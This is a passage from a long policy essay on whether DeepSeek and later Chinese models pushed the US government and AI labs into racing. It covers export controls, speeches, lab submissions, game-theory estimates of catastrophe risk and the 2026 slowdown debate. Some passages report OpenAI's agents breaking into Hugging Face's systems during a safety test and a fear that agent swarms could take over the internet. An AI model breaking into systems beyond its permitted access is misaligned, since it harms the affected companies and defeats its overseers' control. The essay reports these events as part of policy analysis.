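DeepSeek therefore looks like the kind of competitor that the American labs' clauses describe, but its models in 2025 were probably not capable enough to trigger them. That may change. Anthropic already applies special protection to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Open-weight models are four to ten months behind, so one that could give the same help without similar protection is likely to appear soon, if it hasn't already.

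### Testing after Kimi K3

In the summer of 2026, eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were again complaining about time, saying labs now gave them days with a model instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit usage limits. If some testers had recently been getting weeks, the cut to days that the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 can't have been universal or permanent.

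Competition is only part of the explanation. Larger tests had become very expensive, and models had become better at detecting tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed the short testing periods and limited access largely on outside testing being voluntary for labs, which means testers have to "stay on their good side". By his reasoning, a lab with no close rivals could impose the same limits.

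In August 2026, less than four weeks after Moonshot released K3, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because of worries about its hacking abilities. This may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly did so for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The delay suggests that closer rivals don't always lead labs to take less care. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test, and such a public incident gave OpenAI reasons to slow down however close Moonshot was.

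## How the case made in US policy changed

American officials were already describing AI as a contest between countries before Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January 2025. Comparing what they said and did before and after that date is only a rough test of whether DeepSeek made the government hurry, because Trump had taken office a week earlier and would have changed AI policy anyway.

### The policies that came first

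The Biden administration had also been competing with China. In January 2025, its last month, it published the diffusion rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and model weights. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* describes the rule's three tiers, with few restrictions on close allies, some limits on most other countries, and strict controls on adversaries. One aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries, according to Meyer's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025).

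Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on 20 January, the day R1 came out, as the legal database Counsel Stack records. The 2023 order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In Miami a week later, Trump said he had revoked it so that AI companies could "once again focus on being the best, not just being the most woke", as quoted in The Daily Wire's *Should Be a Wake-Up Call*.

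The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which Trump signed on 23 January, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to identify any government actions under Biden's order that hindered this goal, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. It also gave them 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. The order contains criticism of barriers to innovation and "engineered social agendas", but no mention of China or DeepSeek.

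The US government had removed the main federal rule on frontier models and made AI dominance its goal before the markets reacted to R1, so DeepSeek seems unlikely to have caused either decision.

### What politicians said afterwards

DeepSeek gave politicians a new argument for things they already wanted. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order, because the order had held American companies back while China had no similar restrictions. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. OpenAI had also released o1 and unveiled o3 while Biden's order was in force, and it was still ahead of DeepSeek, which weakens Sacks' claim that the order had held American companies back.

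On the day of the crash, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said in a short statement in the Congressional Record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that people were calling the DeepSeek news AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. He said this was exactly why he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress. In a longer speech the next day, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he warned that if America fell behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". He asked for legislation and investment, and said DeepSeek was nothing compared with what would happen if China reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) first.

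Other members of Congress were also alarmed but disagreed on what to do, according to NOTUS's *China's DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers*. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, insisted the country was "on the right track".

Two weeks after the crash, Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's best-known speech against caution, at an AI summit in Paris. The Washington Times (2025) quotes its most famous line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." DeepSeek's name does not appear in the *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), though the line sounds like a reaction to the company. Vance mostly argued that heavy regulation would kill a young industry and protect established companies. The Los Angeles Times headlined its report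 *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). Vance also warned about cheap technology that authoritarian governments subsidize and export. His examples were security cameras and 5G equipment, though many listeners probably thought of DeepSeek.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares this to the space race. It mentions China several times but does not mention DeepSeek.

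| Date in 2025 | Text | Wording | Names China | Names DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Stargate announcement | "secure American leadership in AI" | no | no |
| 23 January | Trump's AI order | "global AI dominance" | no | no |
| 27 January | Trump in Miami | "competing to win" | yes | yes |
| 28 January | Schumer in the Senate | "AI's Sputnik moment for America" | yes | yes |
| 11 February | Vance in Paris | "won by building" | no | no |
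| July | AI Action Plan | "a race to achieve global dominance" | yes | no |

The speeches of late January name DeepSeek, but the formal policy documents don't. This omission is weak evidence that DeepSeek didn't influence the documents, since governments often avoid publicizing a foreign company. But the goal of dominance is the same in January and July, and the main change is that the July text describes a race and names the opponent.

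DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in two parts of the Action Plan. Trump's January order did not mention open-weight models, but the plan encourages American companies to publish them because they "could become global standards" and therefore have "geostrategic value". The plan also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to assess the security risks of using them. The center published its tests of DeepSeek's models two months later. R1 was the most famous Chinese open-weight model when officials wrote the plan, so it very likely influenced both parts.

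The plan did include work on safety. It called for research on how models work internally, tests of how useful frontier models would be for cyberattacks and weapons, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But the tests were to be done "in partnership with" developers, and nothing in the plan required a lab to delay a dangerous model.

Trump also did things that made winning the race harder. On the day of the crash he threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that this was "in clear tension" with building data centers. Tariffs would make chips more expensive for US companies, so the threat shows that the administration cared about more than beating DeepSeek.

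### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

The White House invited companies to comment on the Action Plan before writing it, and OpenAI and Anthropic cited DeepSeek in support of quite different requests.

OpenAI wanted protection from state laws. In its submission of 13 March, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote that DeepSeek showed that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". His argument had several steps:

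1. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year.
2. States can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.
3. Complying would slow the American companies down.
4. China is close behind and would benefit.
5. The federal government should therefore offer companies a voluntary partnership and shield those that join from state rules on frontier models.

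R1 is evidence only for the fourth step. The third step matters at least as much, and the submission doesn't estimate how much time or money OpenAI would lose because of any law. Most proposed bills never become law, so the figure of 781 is little help in estimating this. OpenAI's example of the rules it had in mind was California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models. OpenAI had opposed the bill in August 2024, five months before R1, and the governor had vetoed it.

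Fortune (2025) noted the contrast with Altman's frequent earlier calls for AI regulation. But the change had started before DeepSeek gave OpenAI a better argument for it.

Despite his warnings, Lehane did not seem very surprised by R1's low price. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that R1 was noteworthy as a "gauge of the state of this competition" rather than for what it could do. He also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" without giving a source. Amodei, a critic of the Chinese government, described DeepSeek's staff as "smart, curious researchers" but said they were beholden to an authoritarian state.

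Anthropic had sent its submission a week earlier. It also offered to help "maintain and strengthen America's dominance" (Anthropic, 2025), but its requests included more government involvement in safety. According to *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, it wanted the government to get better at testing models, labs to improve their security, and the country to build 50 gigawatts of power for AI, about 4% of the capacity of the US grid. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) lists tighter chip controls among Anthropic's top requests.

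Anthropic singled out the H20, the Nvidia chip that could still be sold legally in China. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) quotes the company's warning that the H20 "can be used to train and run powerful models". Amodei had been more careful in his ChinaTalk interview with Schneider, where he called the H20 unsuitable for training but good for running models. He still wanted to ban it, because reasoning models do much of their computation while running.

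Neither company changed its mind because of R1. Amodei had argued for stronger chip controls a few weeks before the crash, and OpenAI had already opposed state rules. Both also stood to gain, since OpenAI would have fewer legal duties and Anthropic's Chinese rivals would have fewer chips. The Action Plan gave each of them something. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when allocating AI funding, though it said states could pass "prudent laws". It also called for tougher enforcement of chip controls. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said many of the recommendations reflected its submission, but also asked for strict export controls and transparency rules.

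### Whether R1 showed that chip controls had failed

Some critics of the controls took R1 as proof that China could build strong models despite them. Others thought the controls had backfired. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by Kahn, wrote that by limiting China's access to chips, the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation".

Zhang's claim is partly right. DeepSeek developed its scheduling methods in response to the H800's slow links, but its largest saving came from mixture of experts, which is worth using on any chip. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

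The claim that the controls failed relies on models trained with chips sold before the government tightened the rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first rules, of October 2022, and sold in China until the government closed that loophole in October 2023. R1 therefore shows that the 2022 rules were badly designed, but it is little evidence about the stricter ones that replaced them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%, and might need another year or two to have a serious effect.

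Amodei went further and argued that R1 made the controls more important. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. At that price, two million would cost $40 billion. He reasoned that a company could hide $1 billion of smuggling, but could hardly hide $10 billion or more. If China couldn't get millions of chips, he argued, only America and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a while.

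Amodei also made a safety argument to Schneider. He accepted that if America slowed down alone, China would "just jump ahead", so America could slow down safely only if it had a lead. A country can gain a lead by going faster or by holding its rival back, and going faster leaves less time for care. If controls on chips sold to China put America two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its own models safe. This works only if American labs use the lead for safety, which the controls don't require.

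His prediction about millions of chips looks doubtful for training. At V3's efficiency, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, would take about 81 million GPU-hours. The roughly 20,000 H800s and H100s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek could finish it in about five and a half months, so a ban aimed at stopping purchases of a million chips would not prevent it.

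Amodei's case is stronger for everything else a lab does. Running experiments and serving customers both take enormous numbers of chips, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3. Meyer reported that DeepSeek named access to chips as its biggest bottleneck. The controls seem to have limited the amount of AI that Chinese companies could sell more than the quality of their models.

### From the H20 to the H200

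Amodei's plan needed export controls to stay strict, but the government loosened them after a few months. At first the shock seemed to push policy his way. At a Senate hearing two days after the crash, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, suggested stronger controls and tariffs, according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*. In April 2025 the government stopped H20 sales to China by requiring a licence.

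The House committee on competition with China published a report on DeepSeek the same month. According to Liu and Widder (2026) in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, the committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Designing a chip to fit the rules is legal, so the first accusation is a complaint about the rules themselves. Smuggling chips through Singapore would be a crime, but asking about it doesn't show that it happened.

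| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | first controls on advanced chips, which the H800 complies with |
| October 2023 | ban on the H800, with the weaker H20 still allowed |
| January 2025 | Biden's diffusion rule |
| April 2025 | licence requirement stops H20 sales |
| May 2025 | Trump's administration drops the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | it agrees to allow H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 |

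The H20 reversal came in the same month as the Action Plan, which called for "creative approaches" to enforcing chip controls. Anthropic objected that H20 sales could undermine American dominance, according to Blockchain News' *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Bolster US Leadership*.

The H200, which Trump approved for sale to China in December, is several times as powerful as the H20 and good for training. Schumer called the decision "selling out America" in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump's Reckless Decision*. In January 2026, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). He added that Chinese AI leaders said the chip embargo was holding them back.

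Within a year of R1, the administration was letting China buy better chips than the ones DeepSeek had used, which is some of the best evidence against the simple story that DeepSeek frightened the government into racing. Supporters of the sales also had a competitive argument. Schneider told Amodei that, according to Nvidia, selling fewer chips in China gives Huawei more customers and helps it improve. Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but thought that would be too late to matter. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips in 2026, which suggests he was too confident about the timing, though it doesn't show that selling more Nvidia chips would have prevented this.

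Politicians could use the same race to argue for banning a chip or for selling it, so an official's belief in the race is a poor guide to what that official will do.

### The Sputnik comparison

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an ally of Trump, helped popularize the comparison with Sputnik, and within a day Schumer had used it in the Senate. *No, DeepSeek isn't America's AI Sputnik moment*, an opinion piece in The Hill, rejected the comparison almost immediately. Fist, of the think tank Institute for Progress, was still discussing it in testimony to a House committee that spring.

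The comparison holds for the surprise. Many Americans outside the field had assumed their country was comfortably ahead and found out in one week that it wasn't.

The comparison between R1 and Sputnik is wrong about who was ahead. The Soviet Union put a satellite in orbit before the United States did, whereas DeepSeek was still behind OpenAI. Sputnik also came with an obvious military threat, because a rocket that can reach orbit can carry a warhead to another continent. R1 gave China no comparable new weapon.

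Within a year of Sputnik, Congress created NASA and passed a large education bill, but nothing on that scale followed R1 in its first year. The huge spending on AI came from companies, which had planned much of it before the crash.

The years after Sputnik also show the danger of racing on bad information. American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had a lead in long-range missiles, the "missile gap". By 1961 US intelligence had found that America was ahead, but the country still went on to deploy about a thousand more long-range missiles.

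### Whether talk of a race creates one

Well before DeepSeek existed, the philosopher Stephen Cave and the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. If leaders believe that the winner takes everything, they have a reason to cut corners on safety and to treat cooperation as weakness. Their rivals see this and speed up too, and AI development becomes a race.

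The mechanism is plausible. A president who announces that his country must dominate gives the other side a good reason not to trust him. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms race when they don't trust each other to stop.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China's government was racing to build superhuman AI. Lehane, however, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and China does have an official goal of leading the world in AI by then. But China could meet that goal by putting ordinary AI into its factories and hospitals, without trying to be first to AGI.

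Liu and Widder applied a similar idea to DeepSeek, comparing American government texts, Chinese state media and online discussion in both countries. They describe a loop in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which then become evidence that the race is real. American export controls led Nvidia to make the weaker H800 chip, DeepSeek did well with it, and American officials cited that success as a reason for more controls. In China, the state news agency Xinhua described the same controls as an attempt to strangle the country's industry, and claimed that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that they could hold back Chinese AI.

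Their comparison shows well how each side used one event to support what it already believed, but it explains less well what the governments then did. If the loop worked as described, controls should have kept tightening, but the United States began selling H20s again six months after R1. A study of texts also can't show that anyone would have spent less without the talk.

The usual reply is that the rivalry is real whatever people call it. Outside observers said in The Hill in July 2025 that the administration wasn't exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. One of them worked for the investment firm Wedbush, whose clients buy technology shares, so he isn't a neutral judge of the industry. Amodei made a better argument to Schneider, that a law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at once but nothing can bind the United States and China in the same way. Since AI has great economic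 and military value, he expected both countries to build it as fast as they could "by default".

The United States and China have real reasons to compete, but talk of a race can still make them compete harder or over the wrong thing. Even Amodei thought the two countries might cooperate if someone produced really convincing evidence that AI endangered everyone, and he told people who wanted a pause that finding this evidence should be their first job. In DeepSeek's case, talk of a race seems to have had its clearest effect inside the United States, where it gave OpenAI and Sacks a more appealing argument against regulation than saving companies trouble.

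### Talks and new restrictions in 2026

Kimi K3 raised the questions of January 2025 again, and the administration again had no settled answer. In July 2026 Chow described Washington as stuck on three of them: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to use American AI. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," said Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

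By then the government had become more willing to slow its own companies. Weeks before K3 came out, it had temporarily restricted Claude Fable 5 and limited the first release of GPT-5.6, although Chinese labs were close behind. In September Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with leading companies. These decisions suggest the government did not think that any delay would hand the race to China.

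The United States and China had also begun discussing AI directly. In February 2025, Amodei had said that earlier American attempts to talk about AI safety met with little interest from China. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and in mid-November Liu and Widder wrote that he and Trump were expected to continue discussing AI that week at a summit in Shenzhen. The administration that had promised dominance was willing to discuss AI with its main rival, though talking doesn't commit either country to slow down, and both kept building.

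Congress was moving towards restrictions on Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs found that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were choosing these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough. Amodei had claimed in January that Anthropic almost never lost a business contract to a Chinese model, but that may not count companies that download a free model without ever asking Anthropic for a price.

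The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models, which the Action Plan had proposed 16 months earlier. Neither recommendation requires American labs to release frontier models sooner or test them less. A ban could take some pressure off those labs by protecting part of their market from cheaper Chinese competitors.

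## Whether cheaper entry weakens the case for restraint

DeepSeek gave OpenAI and Sacks an argument against regulation, but a rival that can continue matters more to some kinds of restraint than to others. If Anthropic holds a model back by itself, every other lab can continue. If Congress makes every American lab hold back, foreign labs can continue. If the United States and China agree that both will hold back, only labs in other countries can continue.

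| Who slows down | Who can carry on | Nearest example by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One lab | every other lab | Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research |
| All labs in one country, by law | foreign labs | no US law, only temporary limits on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Labs in several countries, by agreement | labs elsewhere, and secret projects | a US–China hotline for reporting incidents |

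### The argument from futility

People who think that cheap AI makes restraint pointless usually reason like this:

1. Holding back prevents a dangerous system only if everyone able to build it holds back.
2. That can happen only if such builders are few and some authority can bind them all.
3. DeepSeek showed that a newcomer with modest funds can get close to the frontier, so the builders will soon be many.
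4. Whoever holds back therefore gives away the lead and prevents nothing.

Amodei made part of this argument to ChinaTalk in February 2025, saying China would "just jump ahead" if America slowed down alone. The next month, Lehane made a similar argument against state laws on OpenAI's behalf. By September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson was also making it, saying that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

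None of these three depended on frontier AI being cheap for everybody. One capable rival in China is enough to make the argument against an American law, and China had capable labs before R1. Cheap entry matters more for an agreement between states, because if dozens of countries could build frontier models, all of them would have to sign.

The argument is strongest against a permanent ban on a fixed level of capability. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million at V3's cost per operation. If the cost of reaching the same capability falls fourfold a year, it will be about $43 million after one year, $11 million after two and under $3 million after three. A ban that initially had to cover a handful of companies would eventually have to cover thousands.

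But the labs and officials who discussed restraint in 2026 mostly wanted to delay the next level of capability, and cheap entry had done much less to increase the number of companies that could reach it first. Gul counted three serious contenders that November. A rule binding those three would have some effect until other companies caught up, so its value depends on how long that would take.

### Whether the followers would slow down too

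A follower that copies the leader's outputs and methods has less to copy when the leader slows down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that if American labs halted, Chinese labs would take about a year to catch up, because much of their progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

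Those two numbers are a measure of how dependent the followers are. If Chinese labs need 12 months to cover what would normally take them four to eight, they're moving at one third to two thirds of their usual pace. After a six-month American halt, they would have closed half the gap, leaving the United States two to four months ahead.

The one-year estimate is a forecasting group's judgment and may be too generous. DeepSeek couldn't copy o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid it, but worked out its own training method within months. It did learn from OpenAI that such a model was possible. Chinese labs also publish a lot, so they can learn from each other even if American labs stop publishing. But Liu and Widder found that engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, cheered R1 while noting that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

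Followers also have fewer chips, which matters more once no lab ahead of them is making discoveries they can copy. In Gan's model of AI research, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the computing devoted to it. A lab with a tenth of the leader's computing would then move at about 32% of the leader's pace, close to the 35% that Tadepalli's formula gives. It would need about 19 months to make the progress the leader made in six. That is probably an overestimate, since matching a known result takes fewer resources than finding it, but followers lose this advantage once they pass the point where the leader stopped.

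This objection depends on China remaining short of chips. The day after the crash, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025) that R1 had exposed weaknesses in American AI policy but had not invalidated export controls. The US government has since allowed sales of the H200 to China, so the argument that scarce chips make a slowdown safe is weaker than it was in early 2025.

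### More builders, and rules that bind them all

Step 4 of the futility argument assumes that only one party restrains itself. A rule that binds everyone is more useful when there are more builders. In Gan's main calculation, a common rule on how much computing labs may devote to making models more capable lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 6%, however many labs there are. Without the rule, labs race harder when there are more of them, so the rule reduces the risk by 47 percentage points with two labs and 75 with four.

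A rule of restraint also becomes harder to enforce as cheaper entry brings in more developers. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance each year of cheating without being caught. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with five developers and 33% with 20. In a race, a single cheat may be enough to make the others abandon the rule.

The AI Futures Project thinks that checking American labs would be fairly easy. Auditors with the same access as employees could see how a company uses its chips, and whistleblowers and harsh penalties would deter most cheating. A government is harder to check because it can tamper with its own data centers or run chips that the inspectors don't know about. For an agreement with China, the group wants monitoring hardware such as network taps, which record the traffic between machines, with work on them starting well before anyone signs.

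Cheaper training makes hidden chips more dangerous, because fewer of them are needed to train a given model. A treaty may therefore need to cover fairly small clusters and lower its limits as training takes fewer chips.

### What one lab can achieve alone

Cheap entry undermines restraint most when only one company holds back. Gan tests this case with three racing labs that each start by devoting 50% of their computing to capability research, at which point the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then fixes one lab at a lower share and lets its two rivals choose their best response.

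| Share used by the lab that slows down | Rivals' response | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if a rule binds all three | Part of the rule's benefit it gets alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The labs would together choose the 0.06% in the top row, which is almost a halt. Even then, the rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The rivals slow down because each now has a better chance at the prize, and so more to lose in a disaster.

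One company's restraint cuts the risk from 75% to 57%, a large benefit that doesn't fit the claim that holding back alone achieves nothing. Most of the fall comes from the careful lab almost ceasing to add danger of its own. If the rivals had carried on at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their response accounts for only the last four points. If a newcomer took the careful lab's place and raced as hard as the others, as DeepSeek did, there would again be three racing labs and the benefit would disappear. This is how cheap entry does the most harm.

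By Gan's formulas, the careful lab would also need 69 months to get through the dangerous period, while its rivals would need about 20, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. Even counting the lower risk of disaster, its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth. Under a rule that bound all three labs, each one's payoff would more than triple. A lab can therefore sincerely ask the government to slow every lab while refusing to slow down alone, though a lab that only wanted to look responsible could say the same.

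More competitors can also make the rivals respond badly. When one lab slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if

prize ÷ each lab's own stake > N(N − 2)

where N is the number of labs. With a prize three times the stake, as in Gan's example, two labs slow down together, three don't react to a small change, and in a field of four or more the others want to speed up. (In his main case, four labs are already racing as fast as the model allows, so they couldn't.)

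The model may understate what a leader can do alone. The labs in it don't learn from one another, but real followers copy the leader, so a leader that slowed down would also slow them somewhat. The model also leaves out influence by example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in it. That seems plausible for a practice that requires little sacrifice, but less so for giving up the lead.

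### A shorter lead leaves less time

A leading developer can use its lead to pause and make its systems safer before anyone catches up. If R1 showed that the lead was shorter than people had thought, the developer has less time for that work. This is a separate argument because it doesn't assume that many developers can build such systems or that a pause would be hopeless.

Gan's model can put rough numbers on this. It starts from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe and a regime of strict safety checks lowers that to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the beginning of the dangerous period, during which safety research continues. For a pause of L months, the cumulative danger is then

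H = 0.027 × (1 − e^(−0.086L)) + 1.39 × e^(−0.086L)

and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The first term is the danger of running existing models during the pause. The second is the danger of continuing afterwards, which shrinks as researchers learn more.

| Months spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 6 | 57% |
| 9 | 48% |
| 12 | 40% |

Suppose a leader wants to stay three months ahead in case its rival is closer than it looks. With a 12-month lead, it can spend nine months on safety, and the risk falls to 48%. With a six-month lead, it can spend only three, and the risk is 66%. Halving the lead cuts the time for safety by two thirds. The percentages come from untested assumptions, but for any leader that keeps a fixed reserve, a shorter lead reduces the time for safety by a larger proportion than the lead itself.

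The usual reply is that a lab needn't spend its lead on safety. A lab that is 12 months ahead but spends only three of them on safety ends up at 66%, the same as the lab with the shorter lead. A lab that is six months ahead and spends all six on safety does better than both, at 57%. A longer lead makes it easier for a lab to be cautious but doesn't ensure that it will be, which is also the weakness in Amodei's case for getting ahead through export controls.

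OpenAI reportedly spent six months testing GPT-4, when no other company was close, but about a week testing GPT-4o, when Google and Anthropic had caught up or nearly so. That fits the idea that a shorter lead leaves less time for safety. But those rivals were American, and GPT-4o came out eight months before R1.

Cheaper entry also hasn't clearly shortened the American lead. Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind in January 2025, and the AI Futures Project gives a range of four to eight months for August 2026. R1 mainly showed that the lead was shorter than people had thought. Anyone who had planned to use a two-year lead for safety work needed a new plan in 2025, but they had never had that much time.

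Theft could make the American lead over China shorter than benchmarks suggest. The AI Futures Project points out that American labs can't yet keep out a determined foreign government, so China might steal a powerful model soon after an American lab built it. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States further ahead than racing would.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

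Close rivals do not seem to make restraint politically impossible. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came within three points of the leading model. That same month, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development.

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown.

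Amodei dismissed the idea of a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

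An American slowdown can't provide that much time if China doesn't slow down too. The AI Futures Project thinks it could gain "at most a year or so", while an agreement that included China could gain years and possibly decades. Amodei's plan takes this problem into account. Labs would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

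Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and offered evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare case of the major labs agreeing on something so critical, but noted that other forces were still pushing them to go faster.

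This is good evidence that labs with close rivals could still discuss restraint. It does little to show that they slowed down, since a chief executive can support a general slowdown without giving anything up while nobody else has agreed to one. Berkowitz doubted that companies with so much money at stake would restrain themselves unless they were sure their competitors would too.

Critics also saw a commercial motive. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He didn't think the industry should police itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on everyone's speed protects whoever is ahead when it starts.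 That is a reason to let someone else set the limit. OpenAI also said in its blueprint for a federal framework that the pace of AI shouldn't be up to "any one lab, company, or special interest group".

### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to four layers of protection:

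- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It also sets no limit on how fast the companies may develop AI, so a lab could pass every audit and still train its next model as quickly as its chips allow.

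Gan predicts that audits won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from arriving early, though they might make labs put more effort into safety. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the risk in his example would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would also raise capability research from 50% of their computing to 75%, because the safety work makes speed less dangerous. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

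That is a criticism of what the accord leaves out. Cutting the risk by 21 points would be an excellent result for a voluntary agreement, but it depends on audits increasing safety research fivefold, which the accord doesn't require. The model also can't predict how good the auditors will be.

All six signatories are American, and DeepSeek and Moonshot promised nothing. On a strict version of the futility argument, the American companies should have refused to sign while Chinese labs remained unbound. They did sign, probably because audits took them little time. So the accord shows that close rivals don't prevent light forms of restraint, but it doesn't show whether American labs would accept a burdensome one.

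### Proposals for a limit on speed

The AI Futures Project had already proposed four ways for the US government to set a limit:

- a temporary pause, with companies using all their computing to serve customers
- a rule that 70% of computing must serve customers and 25% must go to safety research that the company publishes, leaving about 5% for making models more capable
- a ban on using any model younger than about nine months for AI research
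- a ceiling on risk, with outside assessors judging each company and a limit of perhaps 1% a month

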